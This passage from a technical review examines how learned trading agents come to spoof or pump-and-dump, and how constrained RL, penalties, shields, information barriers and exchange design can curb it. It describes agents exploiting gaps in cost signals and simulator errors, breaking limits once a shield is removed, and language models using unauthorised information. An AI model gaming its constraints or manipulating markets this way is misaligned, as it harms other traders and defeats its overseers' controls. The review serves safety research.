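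In the table of invented values, $D$ is the value of other traders' response, which is 10 for the spoofer and 3 for the market maker. A market maker that placed ten such bids would have a $D$ of 30, although every bid would still be profitable without the response. $D$ grows with the amount of trading and does not measure whether the trader was willing to have its orders filled. Nandi and colleagues therefore say that it is not a legal measure, and use it only to see how much of the gain a control removes.

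Checking whether the whole strategy makes money without the response does not solve the problem either. In separate runs under the same response, the patient market maker roughly broke even, averaging −0.2 tick-lots. Subtracting its $D$ suggests a loss of about 11 without the response, although both estimates are imprecise. The response reduced the manipulative schedules' losses, but they still lost money because they paid the spread on every market order.

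Removing only the displayed orders is more informative. For the manipulative schedules, this usually lowered wealth by exactly as much as switching off the response, so the displayed orders added value only through their effect on prices. A market maker trades through its displayed orders, so removing them would end its business. This comparison works well for pure bait, but a program that mixed bait with honest quotes would be harder to classify.

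All these measurements depend on how the simulated traders respond. When that response was estimated from Apple instead of Microsoft, the script's $D$ was 0.50, about a twelfth of the Microsoft value. Nandi and colleagues attribute most of the difference between such stocks to how they converted market prices into simulator units. Their estimates also come from ordinary order books, so bait may have less effect than these estimates suggest.

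As a check, they placed displays in ABIDES, a separate simulator where over a thousand trading programs react to one another and no price response is imposed. Small displays near the best price moved it about as much as the Microsoft estimate predicted. But a display six times as large moved it no further, and one placed five ticks away barely moved it within a second. $D$ is therefore probably too high for schedules with large displays.

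$D$ can also miss an attempt to mislead. A program that posts bait nobody reacts to has a $D$ of zero, but under Ashton's definition it still intends to mislead if it expects the bait to work.

### Penalties on side effects

Researchers in reinforcement-learning safety have tried to penalise an agent's effects on its surroundings without listing every forbidden effect. The standard example of the problem is a robot that breaks a vase because its reward doesn't penalise breaking it. A similar penalty might discourage a trading program from distorting prices without anyone having to define spoofing.

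*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the present state is from a baseline state. The measure, relative reachability, is the average reduction in the agent's ability to reach other states. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs a larger penalty than breaking one.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that the agent could earn under that reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then trains on

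$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary rewards can be random. In a small grid world, five of them were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner from which it could not be retrieved.

It is difficult to choose a baseline for measuring an agent's effect on a market because every trade moves the price at least slightly. Krakovna and colleagues found that using the starting state, the obvious choice, leads agents to interfere with changes they did not cause. In one test, the agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. A trading program penalised for any departure from the opening price could reduce its penalty by trading against genuine news, and this could hold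 the price at an artificial level.

Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In one test, an agent penalized for departing from this baseline earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be broken, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, a trader that has pushed a price up would keep being penalized until the price came back down. This would give it another reason to sell, which is the second half of a pump-and-dump.

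Both groups prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent is penalized for each change only once. To capture delayed effects, they also simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing afterward. But a trader that does nothing leaves its orders in the book, so the simulation would leave a spoofer's bait bid standing, just as it would an honest bid. The two bids would receive the same penalty because the formula depends on the state and the action, not on what the agent plans to do next.

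A penalty of this kind fits prohibitions on market effect better. If two traders bought the same number of shares, it could penalise one more heavily for trading on a quiet day and moving the price further. It would need a good model of other traders' responses, just as $D$ does. It would also have to measure the effect on other people directly, since attainable utility covers only what the agent could achieve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary rewards with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the strength of the penalty after each observed violation, but someone still has to recognise the violation.

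### Whether a profit-maximiser has intent

A more basic objection to looking for intent is that a program trained only for profit has no other aim. Cartea and colleagues call the spoofing in their model unintentional because the market maker never gave its program an action that spoofs. If the market maker did not intend the spoofing either, there may seem to be no intent to find.

Inferring the program's reward from its behaviour would not identify any order as bait. Ashton mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective that would explain observed behaviour. Applied perfectly to Cartea and colleagues' market maker, it would recover the reward they wrote, which is trading gains minus a penalty for inventory. A market maker that never spoofs could have the same reward but trade in a market where bait does not work, or it could trade in the same market with a larger inventory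 penalty. The inferred reward might still reveal a tolerance for risk that makes spoofing more likely.

Some bait orders that agents learn to place also fall outside the American ban, because the agent sometimes wants them to fill. This was true of the market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model, even though it chose the orders for their effect on other traders.

The reply to the objection is that intent concerns means as well as final goals. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot sent to fetch coffee also intends to obtain the beans and operate the machine. Likewise, a trading program may do everything for profit, but it can seek that profit by getting its orders filled at a good price or by changing what other traders do. Reward inference reveals only the final goal, so learning about the means requires examining the program's plan or changing its circumstances.

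Ashton notes that a court cannot look inside a defendant's head but can inspect an algorithm. Many trading programs learn without predicting the results of their actions explicitly, though Ashton argues that they still plan implicitly, because their value estimates carry information about later rewards. In Cartea and colleagues' model, where a large bid and a small one have the same immediate reward, those estimates reveal part of the plan:

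$$Q(s,\text{large}) - Q(s,\text{small}) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[\Pr(s' \mid s,\text{large}) - \Pr(s' \mid s,\text{small})\right] V(s')$$

The two bids are also equally likely to fill, so the states that follow differ only in the balance of the order book. A positive difference means that the program assigns a higher value to the large bid because of its effect on other traders, which bears on whether the order was meant to mislead. Comparing the values of the states after a fill and after no fill shows whether the program assigns a higher value to the order trading, which bears on whether it intended to cancel the order. More than one unit of a real order can fill, so the immediate rewards would differ, and an analyst would have to separate that difference from the effect on other traders.

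When the value estimates are unavailable or unreadable, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test. The tester guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was one of its reasons for choosing the original policy. They apply the test to a video-game agent trained to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers placed the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition of intent if the agent always adapts optimally and switches policies only for a strict gain.

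Real programs may not meet these conditions. A trained trading policy might keep placing bait bids after they stop affecting other traders, because its inputs don't reveal the change. It would then seem to have no intent to influence those traders, even though it learned to place the bids because of that influence. Retraining the policy in the unresponsive market would be a fairer test.

The intervention can also change more than the tester meant it to. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but the added sentence may have alerted it to what the text was about. Switching off the price response could likewise alter volatility or the chance of a fill, and a trading program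 might change its behaviour for those reasons.

Even retraining can mislead when two actions are equally good. In Cartea and colleagues' model, a large bid and a small one would have the same value if neither affected other traders. A retrained program could keep choosing the large bid by chance, and the test would miss the original motive. A small penalty for order size during retraining would break the tie, so a program that had placed large bids only for their effect on other traders would stop placing them.

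## Constrained reinforcement learning

A firm that can measure forbidden conduct, even roughly, can use that measure during training. Tsaknaki and colleagues, whose learner arrived at a pump-and-dump strategy, see explicit no-manipulation constraints as a promising next step for trading programs. Constrained reinforcement learning is the usual way to add such constraints. The designer measures forbidden conduct separately from profit and sets a limit on it.

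### Profit within a budget

The formal model is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. For an episode of $T$ steps, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

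Here $r_t$ is the reward, $c_t$ the cost and $d$ the budget. Both totals are expected values under the policy $\pi$.

Suppose an agent makes one trade per episode. Honest trading earns 10, spoofing earns 100, and each spoof has a cost of 1. If the agent spoofs with probability $p$, its expected profit is $10 + 90p$ and its expected cost is $p$. With a cost limit of $d = 0.05$, the best policy spoofs 5% of the time and earns 14.5 on average.

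An agent that spoofs on one trade in twenty solves the problem as posed if its average budget allows that rate. Average budgets suit costs like network delay, where a fast minute can offset a slow one, better than they suit collisions, a contrast raised in an exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Spoofing is more like a collision, because a single instance can be an offence. A budget of zero would rule it out in theory, but only if the cost signal never flags an honest trade.

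### Finding the price of a violation

Most constrained methods turn the budget into a price. They introduce a multiplier $\lambda$, which is the charge for each unit of cost, and work with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. In the policy update, $\lambda$ stays fixed while the agent learns to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It needs two value estimates for this, one for future reward and one for future cost, and it prefers an action whose extra reward exceeds $\lambda$ times its extra cost. In the multiplier update, the training program measures the average cost of the new policy and adjusts the price:

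$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

The penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier, rises when the policy exceeds the constraint limit and falls when it is below the limit, at a rate set by the step size $\eta$. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, shows how to add these updates to standard training algorithms. According to the documentation, a large initial multiplier or step size can leave the agent with little reward, while a small one can let it violate the constraint.

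In the example, a spoof earns 90 more than an honest trade, so the agent prefers to spoof when $\lambda$ is below 90 and to trade honestly when $\lambda$ is above 90. The multiplier settles at exactly 90, the only value at which the agent is indifferent and can mix the two, spoofing 5% of the time.

Training can oscillate instead of settling on one policy. Suppose that $\lambda$ starts at zero, $\eta$ is 1, and each policy update finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$. The agent then spoofs on every trade for the first 95 rounds, which brings $\lambda$ to 90.25. It stops spoofing, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 a round until it is below 90. From then on, one round of constant spoofing alternates with 19 rounds of honest trading. The spoofing rate averages 5% over this cycle, but each policy spoofs either always or never, so a firm that stopped training after the wrong round would deploy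 an agent that always spoofs.

Real training changes the policy more gradually, but similar swings occur. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced violations during training to oscillation and overshoot in the multiplier. The standard update responds only to the accumulated error. They damped the swings by adding terms for the current error and the cost's rate of change.

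### When the cost signal is wrong

Now suppose the cost signal detects only half of the spoofs, at random. The measured cost is $0.5p$, so the agent reaches its budget of 0.05 when it spoofs 10% of the time. The multiplier settles at 180 because the agent is penalized for only half of its spoofs. The average cost recorded during training is 0.05, exactly on budget, although the true spoofing rate is twice that.

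Systematic misses are worse than random ones. If the signal always misses one kind of spoof, and that kind is just as profitable as the others, the agent can use it on every trade. The measured cost is then zero, and the multiplier also falls to zero. A more accurate signal might not help unless it detected that kind of spoof, since training pushes the agent towards whatever the signal misses.

False alerts cause a different problem. If the signal flags a share $h$ of spoofs and a share $f$ of honest trades, with $h$ greater than $f$, the budget allows

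$$p \le \frac{d - f}{h - f}$$

With $h = 0.5$, $f = 0.02$ and $d = 0.05$, the agent can spoof 6.25% of the time. False alerts use up part of the budget, so the agent can spoof less than it could without them. But if the firm sets the budget to zero, the agent can comply only by not trading. The firm therefore has to budget for false alerts, and an agent that learns to trade honestly without triggering them can use that part of the budget for spoofing. A budget of 0.02, meant only to cover false alerts, would then permit spoofing on 4% of trades.

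Measures of market effect can be poor cost functions. In Nandi and colleagues' simulations, a lawful market maker gained more from the price response than some manipulative schedules did, so a constraint on that gain would have restricted the market maker before it restricted those schedules.

### Constraints stricter than an average

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost limit at each update, without waiting for a penalty to build up. It first estimates how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then makes the change that adds the most reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. In the spoofing example, an agent that spoofs 3% of the time and can move one percentage point per update would go to 4%, then 5%, and stop.

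CPO has the same budget as before, so it still permits the 5%. It also depends on good estimates. With 1,000 trades, the standard error on a 5% spoofing rate is about 0.7 percentage points, so the agent could easily exceed the budget without the algorithm detecting it. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning on simulated robots, CPO-based methods kept rewards close to those of unconstrained training but compromised safety, particularly in high-dimensional tasks. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest.

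An average can also conceal very uneven conduct. Suppose an agent trades 100 times a day and has a budget of five spoofs a day. It could spoof five times every day, or 100 times on one day in twenty. A tail-risk constraint tells these apart by limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost on the worst days. If $C$ is the cost of a day and the worst days are the top $1-q$ of them,

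$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) = \min_{z}\left\{ z + \frac{1}{1-q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

For the worst 5% of days, the CVaR is 5 for the first agent and 100 for the second. *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (Zhang, 2025) applies this measure to a market maker's trading losses, which the firm wants to limit on bad days. The measure is less useful for spoofing, because a CVaR limit of 5 would still allow five spoofs every day.

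*Saute RL* (2022) shows how far average and tail costs can diverge. The table gives the cost per episode during training for a simulated car that must reach a goal without running into hazards. Sauté, the paper's method, adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state and is designed to keep every episode within that budget.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
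| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with Stooke and colleagues' update | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR constraint | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The three methods that control only the average cost had about as much cost in their worst episodes as the unconstrained car had in its worst. Sauté nearly eliminated the cost and earned about 5% less reward than the unconstrained car.

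The strictest kind of constraint applies at every step, so compliance at one step cannot offset a violation at another. To enforce it, a Lagrangian method needs a separate multiplier for every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to compute these multipliers. The network oscillates severely under the standard update, so the paper adds a quadratic penalty to stabilize it. A shield is the other common way to enforce a constraint at every step.

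A per-step limit works only if a single step reveals the violation. When an agent posts a bid, the cost signal cannot yet reflect whether the agent will cancel it. By the time the agent cancels, another trader may already have bought at the inflated price. The designer can add recent orders to the state so that the signal covers the whole sequence, but must then define which sequences are spoofing, which was the original difficulty.

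### How reliably agents meet their budgets

Even with a perfect cost signal, a trained agent may exceed its budget. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers for a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor drone to choose how long to wait before each update. The Lagrangian controllers had a violation budget of 1%. In the best checkpoints saved during training, the rate of hard violations was 8% for the pendulum, 35% for the quadrotor and near zero for the cart. By the end of training, the rate had risen to 43% for the pendulum and 59% for the quadrotor. A hard override that replaced the dangerous action kept the rate at zero by construction.

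The pendulum's final violation rate averaged 43% with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so some runs almost always broke the limit and others almost never did. The spoofing agent behaves similarly when its multiplier stays close to 90.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that performance was highly sensitive to the choice of multiplier. Tuning is harder with several constraints. When *LOCU* (2026) tested Stooke and colleagues' kind of update on a task with more than one constraint, only a narrow range of settings kept the agent steadily near its limits. A trading firm would probably have several constraints too, since spoofing, front-running and pump-and-dump need different signals.

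Newer methods do better at meeting constraints. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replaced the multiplier update with a controller designed to cancel disturbances, and cut violations by up to 74%. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changed the objective so that the multiplier's exact best response to a given policy no longer jumps to zero or to its maximum, as it does in the ordinary Lagrangian. Their method met the average budget in all six settings they tested. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also reports meeting the safety threshold on every task evaluated.

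Kwon and colleagues leave the multiplier at zero during training and adjust it only afterwards, while the agent works on tasks it has not seen. This lowered the average cost in all five environments and the average final return in four. They point out that the method does not guarantee the agent meets its budget. One reason is that their program predicts only the cost of the next action. That would be a serious weakness against spoofing, where posting the bait looks harmless at first.

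The success of the newer methods suggests that engineers can probably keep an agent within an average budget when they can measure the cost. The benchmarks use simulators that register every collision or broken speed limit, so they do not test what happens when the cost signal misses half the violations.

### Penalties and fines

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. In the example, any penalty above 90 stops all spoofing, whereas the Lagrangian method with a budget of 5% would lower such a penalty to 90 and allow some spoofing. However, a fixed penalty does not adapt. If the extra profit from spoofing rose from 90 to 120, a penalty of 100 would no longer deter the agent, but the Lagrangian multiplier would rise until the spoofing rate returned to 5%.

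Legal fines resemble a fixed penalty, except that a trader pays one only if caught. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, calculated how a trader who cares only about money would respond to them. The trader has 300 seconds to sell 30 shares of Intel. They can offer shares at the best ask, sell at once with market orders, or post bait bids large enough to make the book buy-heavy while their own offer waits. The trader maximises expected revenue minus a penalty for holding inventory and a second penalty,

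$$\varphi \int_0^{T} b_t\,dt$$

where $b_t$ is 1 while the trader is spoofing and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\varphi$ represents the expected fine per second of spoofing, so it works like a multiplier that never changes.

At each moment, the trader compares $\varphi$ with what the bait would earn. Bait helps the trader's own offer sell sooner and raises the price of the shares still to be sold. In the Nasdaq data from October 2017, the price rose about 0.1 cents per second faster in a buy-heavy book than in a neutral one. That is worth 3 cents per second to a trader with 30 shares left, but only 0.3 cents to a trader with three. With an expected fine of 0.45 cents per second, the trader usually spoofs when the book is not already buy-heavy, but stops when few shares remain.

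The table gives averages from 10,000 simulations at three other levels. Extra revenue is relative to a trader who never spoofs, before any fine.

| Expected fine per second | Shares sold through offers | Shares sold at market | Bait shares bought | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $12.13 |
| $0.027 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $7.07 |
| $0.04 | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $0 |

The trader stops spoofing when the fine is $0.04 per second, which adds up to $12 over the five minutes, nearly the whole gain from unrestrained spoofing. With a fine two-thirds as large, the trader keeps spoofing and still makes more than half of the original gain. The model's assumption that other traders keep believing the bids favors the spoofer. In simulations with no fine and almost no penalty on inventory, the price ended about 52 cents higher than it would have without spoofing, and the people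 who bought at that price bore the loss.

The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If regulators caught 1% of spoofs, a fine would have to exceed 9,000 to outweigh an extra profit of 90. A penalty in training can be much smaller because the program can apply it every time the signal detects a spoof. A trader who budgets for fines is still breaking the law, but an agent that incurs the multiplier's penalty and stays within its constraint budget has met all the requirements of its training.

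### "Laws" that are not legal rules

Zhang (2025), in *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, tested fixed penalties on trading agents. The "laws" are no-arbitrage conditions, mathematical relations between the prices of options (contracts to buy or sell an asset later at a set price). For example, an option with more time left should not cost less than an otherwise identical one with less time. If it did, a trader could buy the longer one, sell the shorter one and make a riskless profit. Prices that break these conditions are inconsistent with each other but not illegal.

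Zhang generated artificial prices that obeyed the conditions and trained a neural network to imitate them. The agents traded only at the prices the network predicted, so they could exploit its errors to earn what Zhang calls ghost arbitrage, a profit that exists only because the simulated prices are wrong. Zhang also penalized some agents in proportion to how far the prices broke the conditions. In the table, higher profit and lower violation scores are better.

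| Strategy | Average profit per step | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without penalty | −0.0022 | 0.0070 |
| Penalty weight 5 | −0.0202 | 0.0065 |
| Penalty weight 10 | −0.0175 | 0.0037 |
| Penalty weight 20 | −0.0204 | 0.0040 |
| Penalty weight 40 | −0.0092 | 0.0047 |
| Never trade | 0.0191 | 0.0055 |

Zhang concludes that simple strategies such as never trading dominate all the trained agents. This is true for profit, but three of the penalised agents had lower violation scores than any simple strategy. The penalty reduced violations, though increasing its weight beyond 10 brought no further improvement. Oddly, not trading earned the most, which suggests that this market rewarded inactivity. Zhang ran each agent only once or a few times and presents the results as a case study.

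The lesson about simulators is probably the more useful one for work on market abuse. If a simulator models the price response incorrectly, an agent may learn a strategy that exploits the error, and a cost computed in the same simulator could be wrong in the same situations. Zhang recommends hard constraints instead of penalties.

### Hard limits on trade execution

Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, combined penalties with hard limits. Their agent has one day to sell 100,000 shares on two simulated exchanges, and each minute it chooses how many shares to sell on each exchange and the lowest price to accept. It has three constraints:

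- It may trade at most 10% of the volume on each exchange in any minute.
- It may not sell for much less than the best bid, with 0.5% below as the example limit.
- It may not trade with itself.

Borjigin and He describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process but use neither a multiplier nor CPO. During training, the agent receives a penalty for each action that would break a limit, proportional to the size of the violation. A shield then changes the action to a permitted one before it reaches the market, for example by cutting an order of 15% of volume to 10%.

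They trained the agent on 4,000 simulated days and tested it on 100 new ones, using the same ABIDES simulator as Nandi and colleagues. The main measure was the shortfall, which is how far the average sale price fell below the starting price, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

| Strategy | Average shortfall | Standard deviation | Largest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
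| Agent with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Agent without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Sales in proportion to expected volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal sales every minute | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Everything at once | 5.50 | 4.5 | about 100% | 0 |

The last row must contain an error, because a strategy that takes nearly all of the volume cannot comply with a 10% cap.

Compliance cost the agent 0.10 basis points, or $10 on a $1 million order, and the difference was not statistically significant. The cost was also about 0.1 in a market with half as many market makers and random traders. The cap itself matters more when it is tight. The shortfall was about 3.5 with a cap of 5% of volume, 2.15 at 10% and 1.85 at 50%.

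The agent without a shield had also received penalties during training, and it still broke the limits 1.7 times a day. In another test, Borjigin and He switched the shield off partway through a run. The agent soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, double the cap, when a burst of trading made this profitable. The perfect record was due to the shield, and the agent had not learned to respect the cap without it.

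After each session, the system is supposed to produce a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof would let a regulator confirm that the trades obeyed the constraints without seeing the trades or the firm's strategy. Borjigin and He only emulated this step, by checking the trading logs and passing them to a mock verifier instead of generating proofs.

None of the three constraints depends on intent, and a program can check them all from volumes, prices and the firm's own orders. The ban on self-trading was never tested because the agent could only sell. If the agent could also buy, the corresponding price rule would stop it from bidding too high, but bait bids usually sit at or below the best bid. The volume cap might limit the size of the bait, as the order-size limit did in Nandi and colleagues' simulations. A session with bait small enough to pass would still be certified as compliant,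 because the proof covers only the rules that the designers wrote into it.

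## Restricting information to prevent front-running and spoofing

Limits on order size and price do little to prevent front-running. A broker's agent that buys 2,000 shares ahead of a customer's order for 50,000 could satisfy all of Borjigin and He's constraints, because the offence depends on what the agent knew. The direct remedy is to hide the customer's order from the agent that trades for the firm. Similarly, exchanges can hide part of the order book, which makes it harder for a spoofer to display orders meant to mislead other traders.

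### Information barriers

Let $m$ be the public market data and $c$ the customers' pending orders. A perfect barrier around a policy $\pi$ means that

$$\pi(a \mid m, c) = \pi(a \mid m)$$

for every action $a$ and every set of pending orders. The simplest way to achieve this is to leave $c$ out of the agent's state. A firm can check the barrier by replaying the same market data with different customer orders waiting. If the probabilities of the agent's actions change, information is leaking.

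The agent that fills a customer's order cannot work behind such a barrier, because it must know whether to buy or sell, how much, and at what limit price. The firm therefore needs two programs. One sees the order and earns reward for getting the customer a good price, and the other trades the firm's own money using only public data. The separation fails if the two programs share memory or a price forecast that uses customer orders.

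Withholding information from an agent is safer than telling the agent not to use it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight language models on economic tasks. In the privacy cases, the models used information outside its authorised context in 17.7% to 41.7% of their actions. Lawyers are still debating what firms must do about this. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a note in the American Criminal Law Review Online, discusses whether brokers and investment advisers need insider-trading policies written specifically for AI.

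### Evidence of learned front-running

There is much less evidence that agents learn to front-run than that they learn to spoof. The most direct experiment appears to be Dasgupta's *Examining Misbehavior of Artificial Intelligence Traders in Simulated Financial Markets*, a small student project at Bowdoin College supervised by Byrd. Dasgupta trained a broker's agent with deep reinforcement learning in the ABIDES simulator. One version of the agent could see a list of the broker's unexecuted customer orders, and the other could not.

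In the first experiment, customers traded at random and the agent usually lost money. In the second, they traded on their beliefs about the stock's value, and the agent did much better, but its overall results were indistinguishable with and without the list. Looking closely at one simulated day, Dasgupta found several cases in which the agent with the list placed an order before a customer's order in the same direction reached the exchange, but cautions that this may be coincidence.

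Coincidence is quite plausible, because if customers buy and sell equally often, about half of the agent's purchases will come before a customer's purchase by chance. A better test would compare how often the agent without the list bought before a customer did, but Dasgupta doesn't report this. The equal profits also suggest that the agent gained little from the list, perhaps because the customers' orders barely moved the price or because it had not learned to use the list. A stronger experiment would include a few customers with orders large enough to make front-running clearly profitable.

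Human traders' records are also ambiguous evidence of front-running. *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (2026) tested whether traders' own orders predicted those of their firms' clients, or the reverse. It found correlations of this kind for around ten traders but notes that they do not establish front-running. A trader and a client may react to the same news at different speeds.

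### Removing a path from the objective

A designer can instead leave information visible and change what the agent gains by using it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train an agent to have no incentive to influence a chosen part of its environment, which the paper calls delicate state. One of its examples is the market price of an asset, since deliberately influencing it may be market manipulation.

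The method starts from a causal diagram. In the simple one below, solid arrows show causes and the dotted arrow shows what the agent can see.

```
client order -----> price -----> profit
     :                ^            ^
     :                |            |
     +........> agent's order -----+
```

The agent's order affects profit directly, by determining how many shares it holds, and indirectly, by moving the price. A path-specific objective removes the indirect path. If $\bar a$ is a default action, such as placing no order, and $P_{\bar a}$ is the price that would follow from it, the agent trains on

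$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = U(a;\; P \leftarrow P_{\bar a})$$

which is the profit from action $a$ calculated at the prices that would have occurred under the default. Bait and pump-and-dump then earn nothing from the price movements they cause.

Front-running needs different treatment from spoofing because the profit comes from the client's effect on the price. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) distinguishes what an agent has an incentive to control from what it has an incentive to observe. A spoofer wants to control the price, whereas a front-runner can profit just by observing the client's order.

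Suppose an agent can buy 1,000 shares and sell them a minute later, at a trading cost of $100. Its purchase raises the later price by 20 cents, and a client's purchase, if one is coming, raises it by another 50 cents. The table shows the reward for buying under three ways of scoring the price.

| Price used in training | Client order coming | No client order |
|---|---|---|
| Actual price | $600 | $100 |
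| Price if the agent had not traded | $400 | −$100 |
| Price held at its current value | −$100 | −$100 |

With the path removed, the agent no longer gains by pushing the price up itself, but it still earns $400 by buying ahead of the client. Farquhar and colleagues show the same behaviour in a toy problem where a person blocks the short way to an ice cream. An agent trained on the path-specific objective does not push the person into a river, but it takes the short way if the person falls in by accident.

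Farquhar and colleagues suggest holding the price at its current value as a rough substitute for simulating the default. This would also remove the reward for front-running, along with the reward for every other price forecast, including lawful ones based on public data. A market maker could still learn to earn the spread, but a fund that trades on forecasts would have no reward to learn from.

The designer must also know the market well enough to draw the causal diagram, decide which parts are delicate, choose a default and predict what prices would have done under it. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone cannot identify these effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. A simulator that understates the price response would leave some of the reward for manipulation in place.

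Lawful traders also need to account for how their orders move the price. Borjigin and He's simulations showed that selling a large holding all at once is expensive. An execution agent trained to ignore its effect on the price could sell far too quickly, at its customer's expense. The designer could keep the immediate cost of a large order in the objective and remove only the order's effect on later prices, but an agent selling in stages has to account for that effect too.

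Removing an agent's incentive to cause an effect doesn't necessarily prevent the effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Users' tastes still changed, though more slowly than under ordinary training and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted tastes somewhat. They did not test a trading agent.

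### Hiding part of the order book

An exchange can make spoofing less profitable for every trader, including those whose owners take no precautions. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) proposes hiding the best $K$ price levels on each side of the order book. A spoofer usually places bait orders just behind the best bid, where traders can see them but they are unlikely to fill. If the exchange hides the best two levels, visible bait has to be placed at a lower price, where it is presumably weaker evidence of demand.

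Wang and colleagues simulated 64 ordinary traders and one trader who bought cheaply, posted bids for 200 units as bait and then sold. The ordinary traders bid for one unit at a time, and could either ignore the order book or use it to estimate which prices others would accept. The researchers looked for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching to another available strategy.

Cloaking made spoofing less common in most of the simulated markets and eliminated it in some. Hiding one or two levels of the order book left the ordinary traders better off overall when the asset's underlying value changed slowly or moderately. When the value changed quickly, cloaking did more harm than good, because hidden orders were often out of date by the time traders could see them. Hiding four levels could sharply reduce the number of traders who used the book.

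A spoofer can probe for the hidden levels by posting small bids at rising prices. In the markets where cloaking helped, probing usually improved profits only if the spoofer made several attempts at a time, and more attempts raised the risk that one of the bids would trade. Wang and colleagues conclude that probing isn't worthwhile, but they tested only strategies they had designed themselves, and a learning agent might find a better one.

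The benefit probably varies between stocks. Nandi and colleagues found that prices responded at least ten times as strongly to an imbalance in the order book, relative to the spread, for Intel and Microsoft as for Apple, Amazon and Google. Intel and Microsoft usually had the narrowest possible spread.

### Batch auctions

Some traders get ahead of an order because they are faster, without any private knowledge of it. A frequent batch auction removes much of this advantage by collecting orders for a short interval and filling them together at a single price. If one trader is $d$ milliseconds slower than another and each batch lasts $L$ milliseconds, *Libra* (2019) gives the chance that both reach the same batch as

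$$\frac{L-d}{L} \quad \text{for } d \le L$$

Traders whose orders fall in the same batch have an equal chance of getting the trade. A trader who is one millisecond slower than a rival would always lose in continuous trading, but would win 25% of the time with two-millisecond batches and 33% with three-millisecond batches.

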